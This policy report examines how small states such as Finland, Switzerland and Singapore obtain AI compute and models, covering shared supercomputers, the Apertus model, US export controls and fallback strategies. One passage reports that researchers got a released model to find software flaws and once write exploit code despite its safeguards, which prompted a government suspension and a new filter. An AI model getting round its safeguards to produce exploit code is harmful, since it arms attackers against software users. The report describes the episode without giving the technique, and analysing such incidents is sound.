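Scientists use supercomputers mainly for simulations, such as those of weather or molecules. Rounding errors can grow over billions of steps, so these programs usually store each number in 64 bits, or about sixteen significant digits. Language models tolerate much less precise arithmetic, so developers train them with 16-bit or even 8-bit numbers, which chips process far faster.

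LUMI and Alps are similarly fast in the 64-bit arithmetic scientists typically use for simulation. LUMI's *GPU nodes* lists 380 petaflops (a petaflop is 10^15 operations a second), and *A Research Infrastructure for science with extreme-scale data and computing needs*, from the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS), which runs Alps, lists 435. In 16-bit arithmetic, Alps can reach up to 10,000 petaflops, and LUMI less than half that. AMD designed LUMI's chips largely for simulation, while each main chip in Alps contains an Nvidia H100.

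The table compares them with the largest AI data centre, Colossus 2, using Epoch AI's estimate of its size. The last column assumes that one training run used the whole machine and ran the chips at a quarter of full speed.

| Machine | Main AI chips | H100-equivalents | Time to repeat Grok 4's training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| LUMI | 11,912 AMD MI250X | about 4,600 | 14 years |
| Alps | 10,752 Nvidia GH200 | about 10,800 | 6 years |
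| LUMI-AI (due in late 2027) | AMD MI430X | perhaps 46,000 | 17 months |
| Colossus 2 | Several Nvidia types | 1,475,000 | 16 days |

In practice, no one gets all of LUMI or Alps for years at a time. LUMI's users submit their programs to a batch queue, according to LUMI (2023). Each user requests a certain number of chips and hours, and a scheduling program starts the job when enough chips are free. Researchers apply for time, and reviewers judge the proposals. SpaceX, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor use Colossus 2, and a developer with a cluster like that can keep a single run going for months.

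### How European countries share LUMI

Half of LUMI's time belongs to the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, through which the EU and national governments buy supercomputers together. Eleven countries, including non-EU members Norway, Iceland and Switzerland, share the rest. According to LUMI's *Resource allocation*, each country's share depends on how much it paid, and each allocates its time by its own rules. EuroHPC offers companies up to a fifth of its half, or a tenth of the machine's total time.

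The successor, LUMI-AI, follows the same model on a larger budget. EuroHPC JU (2026) announced in August that it had signed a €387.8 million contract with the French manufacturer Bull to supply, install and maintain the machine. EuroHPC pays half, and Finland, Czechia, Denmark, Estonia, Norway and Poland pay the rest. Switzerland is not taking part. CSC, the Finnish state centre that will run LUMI-AI, promises ten times LUMI's capacity for AI but less than twice its capacity for simulation (*Bull selected to deliver LUMI-AI supercomputer, powering next-generation AI workloads and beyond*).

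Norway is paying €20.4 million towards LUMI-AI, a programme costing more than €612 million in total, which entitles it to just over 3 per cent of the machine, according to Sigma2's *Norway joins LUMI-AI, Europe's new AI supercomputer* (2026). That share should equal about 1,500 H100 chips, more computing power than Norway's best national supercomputer has. Over a year it could supply some 13 million chip-hours, enough to train one or perhaps two models the size of Switzerland's largest if Norwegian scientists used it for nothing else.

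Sharing therefore makes good machines affordable but divides their capacity among the partners. The partners could train a much larger model only if they gave their shares to one project, which would leave less computing time for users such as weather services and cancer researchers. Even all of LUMI-AI would be small by frontier standards. Epoch AI expects the largest AI site to hold about 3.5 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, about 75 times as many as LUMI-AI.

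### Poro, Viking and the sale of Silo AI

Finland's best-known language models came from a partnership between the University of Turku and Silo AI, a private company in Helsinki. The first, Poro, has 34 billion parameters. Luukkonen, Burdge and colleagues trained it on a trillion tokens of Finnish, English and computer code, because too little Finnish text exists to train a large model on Finnish alone (*Poro 34B and the Blessing of Multilinguality*, 2024). It did much better in Finnish than earlier models and was competitive with similar models in English. The training took about 2×10^23 operations, and renting that much computing power would cost around half a million dollars.

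Viking followed later in 2024, with versions of 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters, and added Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic. Both families are open, and the partners trained them on LUMI.

In July 2024, three months after the paper on Poro appeared, Meta released Llama 3.1, whose smallest version scored higher than Poro on tests of general knowledge with less than a quarter of the parameters. It scored 63 per cent on MMLU, a standard test in English, compared with 44 per cent for Poro. On a version of the test in many other languages, it scored 52 per cent and Poro scored 35. Poro may still have written better Finnish, which neither test measures directly.

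That same month AMD agreed to buy Silo AI for about $665 million in cash. Silo AI's roughly 300 staff joined AMD's AI group and mostly stayed in Finland. AMD makes LUMI's chips, and Silo AI had learned on LUMI how to train large models on them, a skill few teams outside AMD had. This experience presumably made the company more attractive to AMD, but Poro and LUMI don't explain the whole price, because Silo AI earned most of its money by building AI systems for industrial customers.

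Silo AI's team kept working with Turku after the sale to AMD. Their next model, Poro 2, came out in 2025 and was built by further training Llama 3.1. AI Singapore had also switched to foreign weights in 2024. Silo AI co-founder Peter Sarlin has since helped start NestAI, a Finnish company that develops AI for drones and other machines. Finland kept the engineers and gained an experienced founder with money to invest, but AMD now decides what most of the old team works on.

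### Private data centres in the north

The largest AI computers in Finland probably belong to private companies. Nebius, an Amsterdam cloud company that is also building Israel's national supercomputer, owns a site in Mäntsälä that the Russian company Yandex built. *Power & grid demand*, a web page that reproduces Epoch AI's list of clusters, lists 8,000 H100s in the first phase of a Nebius cluster in Finland. That is more AI capacity than LUMI has. Nebius rents its chips to AI developers and other businesses.

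Google has run a seawater-cooled data centre in a former paper mill in Hamina since 2011. Microsoft is building several sites near Helsinki, whose waste heat will warm nearby homes. TikTok is having a site built to store European users' data. Finnish-owned firms such as Verda, which also rents out AI chips, are much smaller. In northern Norway, the British company Nscale and the Norwegian group Aker are building a site at Narvik, where Microsoft agreed in 2025 to rent $6.2 billion worth of computing.

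Cheap electricity can't be Finland's only attraction for companies building AI data centres, since power is a small part of the cost. A company may care more about getting a large grid connection soon. Finland also gets about 95 per cent of its electricity from low-carbon sources, which helps companies keep promises to cut their emissions, and its cold air makes cooling easier.

Google sells access to its Gemini models from its Finnish cloud region, so Finland probably counts as a host of frontier AI, but there is no public evidence that anyone trains a frontier model there. Epoch AI's list of large AI sites includes some in Portugal, Malaysia, Indonesia and the UAE but none in the Nordic countries. This suggests Nordic sites are still fairly small, though the list is incomplete.

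### Apertus

Switzerland has used its supercomputer more ambitiously than Finland. ETH Zurich, EPFL and CSCS released the language model Apertus in September 2025, in versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters. In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) list a core team of 17 and about 70 other contributors. They trained both versions on 15 trillion tokens of text in 1,811 languages, about 40 per cent of it not in English.

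Training the larger version took 6.74×10^24 operations, more than the UAE's largest reliably estimated run and slightly more than Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. It used about 6 million chip-hours, which would cost about $12 million at $2 an hour, not counting failures and slow periods. The team estimates that, with these included, repeating the run would take 90 days on 4,096 chips, or nearly 9 million chip-hours.

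The team followed much stricter data rules than most developers. Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to tell AI companies not to copy their pages. The team applied the opt-outs it found in January 2025 to text that others had collected in earlier years, before many owners had opted out. It also removed personal information and, in the larger languages, the 5 per cent of documents that a classifier rated most toxic.

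To keep the model from reproducing its sources word for word, the team did not train it to predict about 2 per cent of the tokens, a method known as Goldfish loss. This makes it hard for the model to repeat a passage exactly. The team tested the method by inserting passages from old books into the training data, some of them 128 times, and found that it largely prevented exact recall.

Anyone can download the weights, the code, the scripts that rebuild the data set and copies of the model saved during training. The licence allows commercial use.

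### Training on a shared machine

Alps needed months of repairs before it could train Apertus reliably. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes what went wrong. Other users' jobs slowed the shared storage, so training speed varied from run to run until the team moved its data to faster disks. A bug in one of Nvidia's software libraries made large jobs crash at the start almost every time. Another bug, in the operating system, kept crashing machines. Programmers had fixed it in 2022, but the newest version that CSCS had approved for Alps still lacked the fix.

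While collecting the data, researchers checked robots.txt files from inside CSCS and contacted so many websites that internet providers mistook the traffic for an attack. If the providers had blocked the centre's addresses, scientists using the centre for other work would also have lost access to outside services.

CSCS gave the project privileges that ordinary users of a scientific computer don't get. It reserved a cluster of about 6,000 chips for AI, kept spare machines ready, raised the time limit for a job to 48 hours, and moved machines over from other groups as the release date approached. A 90-day run still needed at least 45 consecutive jobs, each of which saved its progress and queued the next. Each of the 4,096 chips did about 80 per cent as much work as a chip in a test with only 32, which is respectable for a first attempt at this scale.

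### Scores at release

The team compared Apertus with open models released five to nine months earlier. The table gives some of the results, in per cent. OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, is as open as Apertus. Meta and Alibaba publish the weights of Llama and Qwen but not the training data.

| Test | Apertus 70B | OLMo 2 32B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, English (MMLU) | 69.6 | 77.9 | 87.5 | 83.7 |
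| General knowledge, many languages | 62.7 | 61.3 | 77.8 | 74.8 |
| Common sense, many languages | 55.3 | 53.0 | 53.8 | 48.0 |
| Competition mathematics | 30.8 | 44.3 | 60.3 | 69.2 |
| Short programming tasks | 47.0 | 41.8 | 75.6 | 73.6 |

Apertus performed well in many languages for a fully open model, but was weak in mathematics and programming. An older Qwen model beat it on a test about Switzerland, which the Apertus team wrote in English and the country's four national languages. Before the final stages of training, the 70-billion-parameter Apertus got 60 per cent right and the 8-billion version 62 per cent, while the Qwen model, which was similar in size to the larger Apertus, got 73 per cent.

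Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, a Swiss AI company that uses Apertus, estimates that the model was about two years behind the best American models at its launch. The gap may have been larger, since OpenAI reported a score of 70 per cent on MMLU for GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, although it ran the test differently. The lag formula used earlier also gives about two years, because Grok 4's final run took 74 times as much compute as Apertus's. By any of these estimates, Apertus is well outside the one-year limit for building frontier AI.

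Apertus compares less well with Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, which used slightly less compute for its final run, was released four months later and ended up much closer to the frontier. Several things probably contributed to the gap. The Swiss team had not yet used reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which had greatly improved other models in mathematics and code. Its data rules excluded useful text. It may also have had too little compute for experiments. If its ratio of research compute to final-run compute had matched MiniMax's or Z.ai's, Apertus would have taken at least 24 million chip-hours in all. The Swiss AI Initiative, the programme behind the model, had a little over 10 million for its whole first phase, which ran until September 2024 and covered ten areas of research. Later phases may have had more.

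The larger Apertus model also outperformed the smaller one by less than is usual within a model family. This suggests that using more chips with the same training method would not have helped much.

### Who uses it

Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype* gives the best usage figures. People and programs downloaded Apertus more than four million times in its first year, about twenty times SEA-LION's total by 2025. Oleg Lavrovsky, the project's community manager, knows of at least 70 outside deployments and over a hundred models that others have adapted from Apertus. Downloads overstate use, as they do for SEA-LION, and the deployment count is probably too low because nobody has to report a deployment.

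One of the clearest uses is in the canton of Ticino, whose migration office handles personal documents in many languages and can't send them to a foreign cloud service. CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) reports that Ticino's fine-tuned version of Apertus translates confidential documents better than Meta's Llama Scout. This is a weak comparison, since Scout is a mid-sized model from April 2025 and a fine-tuned model has an advantage on the task it was tuned for. Ticino could also have kept its documents private by running any other open-weight model on its own machines.

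According to CSCS (2026), journalists at the Basel news site Bajour use Apertus to search years of transcripts from the cantonal parliament, and AI assistants for doctors based on the model are under development at EPFL. The non-profit Current AI built a public chatbot on it in seven weeks (Petersen, *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot*). But Liip, a Zurich agency that tested Apertus for answering citizens' questions about the city, has not used it for any client, mainly because its answers too often go beyond the documents they should rely on.

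### What a public model adds

Apertus lets researchers and cautious institutions inspect its training data, which stronger open-weight models don't. AI Singapore, for example, built a version of SEA-LION on Apertus because its staff wanted to know exactly what the original model had learned from. A scientist who suspects that Apertus has memorised a test, or picked up a prejudice from a particular source, can search the data to check. Only the developers can do that for Claude or Qwen.

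EU law requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. Outsiders usually can't check these summaries against the data, but they can check Apertus's. In *Apertus v1.5*, the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin gave the summary 87 out of 100 for transparency, but gave the general information section only 48 for clarity.

Small languages benefit too, though less than one might expect from the total of 1,811 languages, because the training data included very little text in most of them. The most convincing example is Romansh, which about 60,000 people in Switzerland speak. The team made special training material for it and tested translation in both directions, work that a company serving a global market has little reason to do.

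The project has also given about 90 people some experience of building a large model, and they have published what they learned. They diagnosed a network fault on Alps, which led to a fix in libfabric, free software that other centres use, and LUMI has the same kind of network. Some of these people will probably leave for the foreign laboratories in Zurich, in which case Switzerland will have paid to train the frontier companies' staff.

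### Keeping the model up to date

The Swiss team released Apertus 1.5 in July 2026. It accepts images and sound, handles texts four times as long as before, and can reason step by step before it answers. According to the Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus v1.5 8B*, the team continued training the earlier models, adding 2 trillion tokens for the large version and 4 trillion for the small one. For the large version, that is about 13 per cent more training data, far less than leading developers add in a year.

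The developers published no scores with the release. Artificialy and Liip both found the new version clearly better than the old one but still rate it below its rivals. Its main weakness is tasks that require using other software over many steps. Its step-by-step mode doesn't yet work with outside tools, and most of the leading models' recent progress has come from combining the two.

Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says that Apertus is not meant to compete with frontier models. It also could not do so on Alps. The team plans Apertus 2.0 for 2027. Even with all 6,000 chips of the AI cluster for six months, the team could use about 2.3×10^25 operations, roughly as much as OpenAI used for GPT-4 in 2023. Every other AI researcher on the cluster would have to wait during that time.

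## How secure is access to foreign chips and models?

None of the five small states is known to have a current model within a year of the frontier, so those that want the best AI have to get it from abroad. Many policy analysts think relying on foreign AI is the right choice anyway. But the seller's government can stop the sale, as the United States did in June 2026.

### The case for buying

In *Import Imperatives*, the policy analyst Anton Leicht argues that middle powers should import frontier AI under long-term agreements and give up trying to build it.

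Leicht argues that access to the best models matters because companies with weaker AI could lose business to foreign rivals, much as a trading firm loses money when its orders arrive microseconds late. A government with weaker AI could be overwhelmed by legal challenges and regulatory filings written with better AI. Its cyber defenders would face attackers using stolen, jailbroken or open models nearly as good as the best. Leicht claims only that frontier models are likely enough to be needed that a responsible government shouldn't give up access, not that every use requires one.

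Leicht argues that middle powers can't build such models. The leading developers' income helps pay for their next models, and today's clusters result from decisions made years ago, so a government that starts now would be trying to match last year's capacity. A cheaper method is unlikely to close the gap, because finding new methods also benefits from large amounts of compute.

A national laboratory that trails the leaders could be worse than none, because its failure would take a long time to become clear. Ministers who have spent a few hundred million on it will hear that things are going well, and will wait another year before admitting the money was wasted. They may also push companies and public offices to use its models. Leicht would still give such laboratories limited support, as long as it doesn't interfere with imports.

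The rising cost of keeping up with the leaders supports the claim about building. The warning about national laboratories applies less well to small states. The developers of Switzerland's Apertus and Singapore's SEA-LION don't claim to be aiming for the frontier, and neither government requires companies to use their models. South Korea, which aims for 95 per cent of the leaders' performance, runs more of the risk Leicht describes.

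*Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, a Tony Blair Institute report by Song, Tsukioka and colleagues (2026), reaches a similar conclusion. Governments want control over AI, access to the most capable systems, and consistent policies, but they can't maximize all three. The report advises them to secure frontier access first and keep enough domestic compute for essentials such as health care and national security. In *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, a joint report by the think tanks Brookings and CEPS, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) call their version of this "managed interdependence". Their advice may still be sound, but the report discloses that both think tanks receive funding from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, which sell what it tells governments to buy.

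Advocates of buying are less sure how to make access last. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Race Worth Winning* (2026) lists this as an open question. Leicht identifies three dangers. A supplier might raise prices, which buyers can guard against by making it easy to switch. It might ration its computing power in favour of other customers, and since nobody can stockpile AI, the remedy is to buy from data centres in several places. Or the exporting country might cut off access completely. Leicht thought this a remote possibility because it would badly damage the exporter's credibility and its companies.

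### Chip rules that kept changing

Access to chips became uncertain first. In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued a rule that divided the world into tiers. Orrick's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items and AI Model Weights* (2025) reports that exporters would need licences to send advanced chips anywhere except 18 allies, and that most other countries would face quotas. Thomson Reuters' *Understanding the New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and AI Models* lists Finland, Denmark, Ireland, New Zealand and Norway among the 18. Switzerland, Israel, Singapore and the UAE were not included.

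The basic quota allowed each country about 50,000 H100-equivalents up to the end of 2027, though approved buyers could get more. At the usual 25 per cent utilisation, that many chips could repeat Kimi K2.5's final training run in less than a week, but would need about 15 months to repeat Grok 4's. The quota would therefore have let a country train a national model well behind the leaders, but made it hard to host a frontier developer without special approval.

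The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect, and promised a replacement. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* listed some options, including controls aimed at smuggling routes in Southeast Asia. Washington later imposed such controls and made a separate deal with the UAE, but never issued a general replacement. A Singaporean company that planned a data centre in December 2024 could at first import chips without a licence. Weeks later it faced a quota due to start in May 2025. The administration dropped the quota before it took effect, but since November 2026 the company has needed a licence.

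These changes affect future deliveries, but chips already in the country keep working. Access to a model that runs on a foreign company's servers can end within hours.

### Nineteen days in June

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of partners that protect software from attack. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards against misuse. Researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite those safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. The government then learned of their report.

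On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to two of its models, wherever that person lived. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the order covered foreign governments and companies as well as individuals. It also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it turned off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models kept working, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

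The order's legal basis was disputed. The Commerce Department had told companies for years that using software remotely was not an export, and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions that still say so. The January 2025 rule would have put the weights of the strongest closed models on the export-control list, but the Trump administration had withdrawn it, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) nevertheless found the government's legal authority plausible, though the facts were unclear. One customer, a company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

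Foreign politicians reacted within days. On 14 June Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, blamed "over-reliance on certain models" and called for more variety, according to Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026). French and Dutch politicians called for European AI, and by 22 June Britain and the EU were lobbying Washington for exemptions (Chandler, *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of ‘sovereign AI’ Strategies*, 2026).

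On 26 June a second letter restored access to Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners", which were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. It also covered the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. Fable 5 remained unavailable. On the same day OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release its new GPT-5.6 models only to customers the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

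The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 returned only for the approved American organisations, while Anthropic kept negotiating access for its other partners, including foreign ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new filter that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also stops more harmless programming requests. Anthropic also promised American officials early access to major new models and computing power to test them.

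Anthropic says that the original finding was minor and that every model it tested, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit the flaw. If so, the order kept very little from attackers. Anthropic had an interest in saying this, although it also says the government's own testers agreed that Fable 5's safeguards were very strong.

Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, warns against reading the order as a deliberate "kill switch" aimed at allies. That seems right, since it also affected American customers and followed a specific security report. But when a cut-off isn't about an ally, good relations with Washington are not enough to prevent it. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, and British users still lost access to the model.

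### What small states lost

The order applied to all foreigners, so Finland's place among the 18 allies and the UAE's investments in America did not help them. The practical damage was small because Fable 5 had been public for only three days and customers could go back to Claude Opus 4.8 or OpenAI's GPT-5.5. But businesses that had already built Fable 5 into their work had to stop in the middle of tasks, according to Woodward and Rogoyski.

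A national laboratory would not have helped much, because the older American models and the best open-weight ones were better substitutes than any model a small state had trained. On this evidence, the advocates of buying are right that building models is poor insurance against losing access. But they were too confident that the cost would deter governments from ordering cut-offs. An order that covers two models from one company and lasts less than three weeks costs the exporter fairly little, so another government might well issue a similar one.

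Kenneth Tiong, an opposition MP in Singapore, asked the government how big a lag behind the frontier would be acceptable for the country. In its written answer on 7 July, the digital ministry gave no figure (MDDI, 2026). It said that frontier models help with specific uses such as advanced research and cybersecurity, but that these are a small part of demand and capable models are already available for most other uses. The ministry expects export controls to keep affecting access and plans to work with several providers.

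This contradicts Leicht's claim that countries need the best models, and the ministry is probably right for most uses. A model six months old can summarise a hospital's records or answer questions about taxes. Cybersecurity is different, because attackers and defenders compete directly, and open-weight models lag furthest behind in hacking. Mythos 5 was also intended for cybersecurity, and at the start of July it was still available only to Americans. A cut-off would therefore most hurt the small share of demand that the ministry identifies.

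Israeli advice focused on relations with Washington. *The Battle over Access to Artificial Intelligence*, published by the Tel Aviv security institute INSS, recommended that the government secure Israel's status as a preferred partner and invest faster in national computing power. The law firm Barnea Jaffa Lande warned that American export law might now apply to Israeli companies that build products on American models. These companies could lose their supplier and also break the law by passing on access to a prohibited customer.

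The rules remain hard to plan around. In August the Trump administration reportedly finished a "voluntary framework" for the most capable models but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Foreign governments therefore can't read the terms on which their hospitals or banks might lose access to a model.

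### How much national projects rely on foreign suppliers

Many governments have responded to such risks with projects of their own. The CNAS Sovereign AI Index, updated in August 2026, covers 185 projects. About 59 per cent involve infrastructure such as data centres, 32 per cent involve models and 9 per cent involve data.

More than three fifths of the infrastructure and model projects disclose a foreign partner, and four fifths of those have an American one. So about half of the projects openly rely on an American company. Nvidia supplies chips for 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects. Of the 25 model projects that disclose which existing model they started from, 14 used Meta's Llama.

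These figures probably understate the dependence. Some projects don't disclose which chips they use, and a project with only domestic partners can still run on foreign hardware. For example, CNAS lists only Korean partners for South Korea's A.X K1, but SK Telecom trained the model on Nvidia chips. The share of projects without a disclosed foreign partner has risen from 31 to 37 per cent since April, which may reflect more independence or just less disclosure.

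Relying on foreign models also carries different risks from relying on foreign chips. Nobody can take back a copy of Llama that a government has downloaded, and it will run on any suitable machine. But a country that relies on Nvidia chips needs new ones every few years, and the US government can block their export.

### What a fallback costs

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend a mix of cheaper protections for states that can't train frontier models. The table lists each protection's rough cost and main weakness.

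| Protection | Rough cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic data centres running open-weight or licensed models for government and critical services | Tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars | Needs imported chips |
| Fine-tuned models for national languages and priority fields | Less than $10 million each | Only as good as the model it starts from |
| Testing of models, and staff to run them | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Trained staff may leave for foreign companies |
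| Legal control over data, and the power to audit AI systems | Modest | Doesn't replace a model that is cut off |

Even at the high end, all of this would cost a few hundred million dollars. That is about what Singapore spends on its national AI programmes in a year, and far less than staying close to the frontier would cost.

Storing an open-weight model costs almost nothing, but running a large one costs much more. Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 linked AI chips for Kimi K3. At $2 an hour per chip, that comes to about $1.1 million a year, so $100 million a year would pay for about 90 copies of the model. With newer chips that rent for three times as much, the same budget would pay for about 30 copies. Each copy can serve many people at once, so this might be enough for a small country's ministries and hospitals, but probably not for its whole economy. Switzerland could run about 90 copies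 on the AI section of its Alps supercomputer if researchers stopped using that section for anything else.

Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and they may not always be easy to get. In July 2026 the United States was reportedly considering restrictions on them. Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and other companies published a joint statement in favour of open models, arguing that defenders need AI as good as the attackers'. OpenAI and Anthropic made the opposite case to policymakers, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. An American ban wouldn't automatically bind a Finnish hospital, but it could close the American websites and cloud services through which many people get the models. The Chinese government could also tell its companies to stop publishing them. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to keep their own copies, with enough hardware to run them.

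A stored model also falls behind the frontier. If a government could get no new weights, a model eight months behind would be twenty months behind a year later. It could still do routine work but would be increasingly inadequate for cyber defence.

Using several suppliers protects a country against price rises and breakdowns. The main drawback is the extra work of testing each model and keeping software compatible with all of them. A June 2026 memorandum directs American national security agencies to use models from a variety of suppliers. But using two American suppliers doesn't protect other countries from decisions made in Washington. The second letter about Anthropic came on the same day as OpenAI's restricted release. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest adding a supplier from another producing country, which in practice means China. That could lose a small state some goodwill in Washington,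 which has required the UAE to limit its ties with China in return for chips.

Domestic data centres help only if the country also controls the models they run. Companies that used Fable 5 through the large cloud platforms lost access when everyone else did, because the order applied to Anthropic. A copy of a closed model in a Helsinki data centre would probably have become unavailable too. Song and colleagues warn that technology firms market local clouds as "sovereignty as a service", which can make customers more dependent while appearing to give them independence.

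### Promises from Washington

The last protection is a promise from the supplier or its government. Leicht proposes framework agreements between governments and the leading developers that would set terms for the public sector and private companies. The nearest example is the technology agreement between Britain and the United States, which has stalled. An agreement with a developer can help with prices and rationing, but it wouldn't have kept Fable 5 running, because Anthropic had to obey the order, so a guarantee against a cut-off has to come from the American government.

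Woodward and Rogoyski suggest asking for published criteria for any restriction, consultation beforehand, exemptions for allies, and compensation or other remedies if access ends anyway. The United States has some reason to agree. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* argues that overly strict controls push buyers towards other suppliers, as happened with satellites and encryption. CNAS also recommends that the United States make access to its AI more predictable.

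A US promise never to cut off access might not outlast a change of president, or even a brief crisis. The 18 allies given special status in January 2025 lost it four months later, when the United States withdrew the rule that granted it. Woodward and Rogoyski compare AI with satellite navigation. The United States kept the ability to deny its GPS signal in a crisis, and Europe spent billions on its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. Few small states could afford to build their own equivalent of a frontier developer. They may have more success asking for thirty or sixty days' notice of a cutoff than for a promise that it will never happen. Notice would be worth nearly as much to a country that keeps a good open-weight model on its own machines and has practised switching to it.

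## Can small states shape AI they do not build?

A country that buys its AI abroad has to accept the decisions of companies in San Francisco and officials in Washington, unless it can influence them. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends four strategies for countries that can't match the US or China.

| Strategy | What the country does | Chatham House's examples | Main drawback |
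|---|---|---|---|
| Specialise | Becomes hard to replace in one part of the AI supply chain | Netherlands, Taiwan | Needs heavy investment and a correct guess about which part will matter |
| Align | Commits to American or Chinese technology in return for privileged access | UAE | Little room to manoeuvre if the superpower's priorities change |
| Share | Pools money, machines and rules with other countries | European Union | Works only if members trust one another and keep to joint decisions |
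| Hedge | Combines suppliers from several countries | Singapore, Japan | Costs more to run and may make every supplier suspicious |

Chatham House concludes that countries that choose well can secure "durable influence over the global trajectory of AI". Its examples of aligning and hedging support a weaker claim, that countries can gain access to AI. The UAE has obtained chips by aligning, and Singapore can choose among models by hedging, but customers don't usually get a say in a product's design. To get a say, a state must supply something developers can't do without, own part of a developer, or make rules that developers have to follow. Even then, the test for shaping is a documented change in what a developer does.

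### ASML and the Dutch government

ASML, in the Dutch town of Veldhoven, is the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine works in a vacuum and steers the light with mirrors. To produce the light, a laser hits about 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second. ASML spent roughly two decades and more than €6 billion developing the technology. In 2012 three of its customers, Intel, Samsung and TSMC, agreed to put about €1.4 billion into its research. A rival would have to repeat the work without ASML's specialised suppliers.

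The Dutch government decides whether ASML may export its EUV chipmaking machines, but the United States strongly influences those decisions. American government laboratories did much of the early research, an ASML subsidiary in San Diego makes the light sources, and American export law covers many foreign products that rely on American technology. In 2018 the Netherlands licensed ASML to sell an EUV machine to SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. American officials lobbied the Dutch prime minister to block the sale, and in 2019 the government let the licence expire. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China. In 2023, after an agreement with Washington and Tokyo, the Netherlands also began requiring licences for some less advanced machines. Within weeks Washington claimed authority over exports of two even older models.

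These decisions left Chinese AI developers with fewer good domestic chips to train on. Without EUV machines, Chinese factories must print the finest layers in several passes on older equipment, which is slower and spoils more chips. The Netherlands is only partly responsible, because its government had approved the sale before the Americans objected. It got something for cooperating. In 2024 it took over licensing of the two disputed models, and that December Washington exempted Dutch exports from a new set of controls because the Netherlands had its own.

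Using a chokepoint also gives the country it targets a reason to replace it. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Chinese engineers had built a prototype EUV machine, which produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. ASML has a lot to lose, since Chinese buyers accounted for more than a third of its machine sales in 2024.

### TSMC and Taiwan

TSMC, which grew out of a Taiwanese government laboratory, is hard to replace even though its rivals can buy the same ASML machines. A leading chip takes many hundreds of steps to make, and TSMC has had more practice at them than anyone else. It also designs no chips of its own, so Nvidia and Apple can give it their plans without helping a competitor.

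Taiwan's government has found this position difficult to use. In September 2025 it announced limits on chip exports to South Africa, which had downgraded Taiwan's representative office there, but suspended the limits two days later. The United States made the decision that mattered most for AI in 2020, when it barred chipmakers that use American equipment from supplying Huawei without a licence. TSMC gave up a customer that had provided about a seventh of its revenue, and Huawei lost its best source of AI chips.

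Washington has also pressed TSMC to move production to the United States. The company has pledged $165 billion for factories in Arizona. In 2025 the US Commerce Secretary proposed making half of the chips America needs in the United States, and Taiwan refused.

In *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026) compare governments' hopes for AI with the history of oil. One important difference they note is that companies can produce oil only where it lies. When producing countries took control of their oil in the 1970s, foreign companies could not move the fields elsewhere. A chip company, by contrast, can build its next factory in Arizona, and each one that opens there slightly reduces dependence on Taiwan.

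Taiwan's chip factories may still benefit it outside AI policy. Many people there believe that other countries would defend the island to protect the factories, but only a war could test this belief.

### Do the five small states have a chokepoint?

The Netherlands and Taiwan, with 18 million and 23 million people, are both larger than the small states considered here. Each of those five states has something AI companies want, but none has a position as strong as ASML's.

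| State | Its strongest position | Why it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | Nvidia's network equipment, which came from Mellanox | An American company owns it |
| Switzerland | VAT Group, which makes most of the vacuum valves in chipmaking machines | Other companies make valves too, and could probably expand within a few years |
| Finland | Atomic layer deposition, a way of coating chips one layer of atoms at a time | Dutch and American companies bought the leading Finnish specialists |
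| Singapore | Chip factories and packaging plants | Most belong to foreign companies that also have plants elsewhere |
| UAE | Investment capital, including a majority of the chipmaker GlobalFoundries | GlobalFoundries doesn't make the most advanced chips, and money has many sources |

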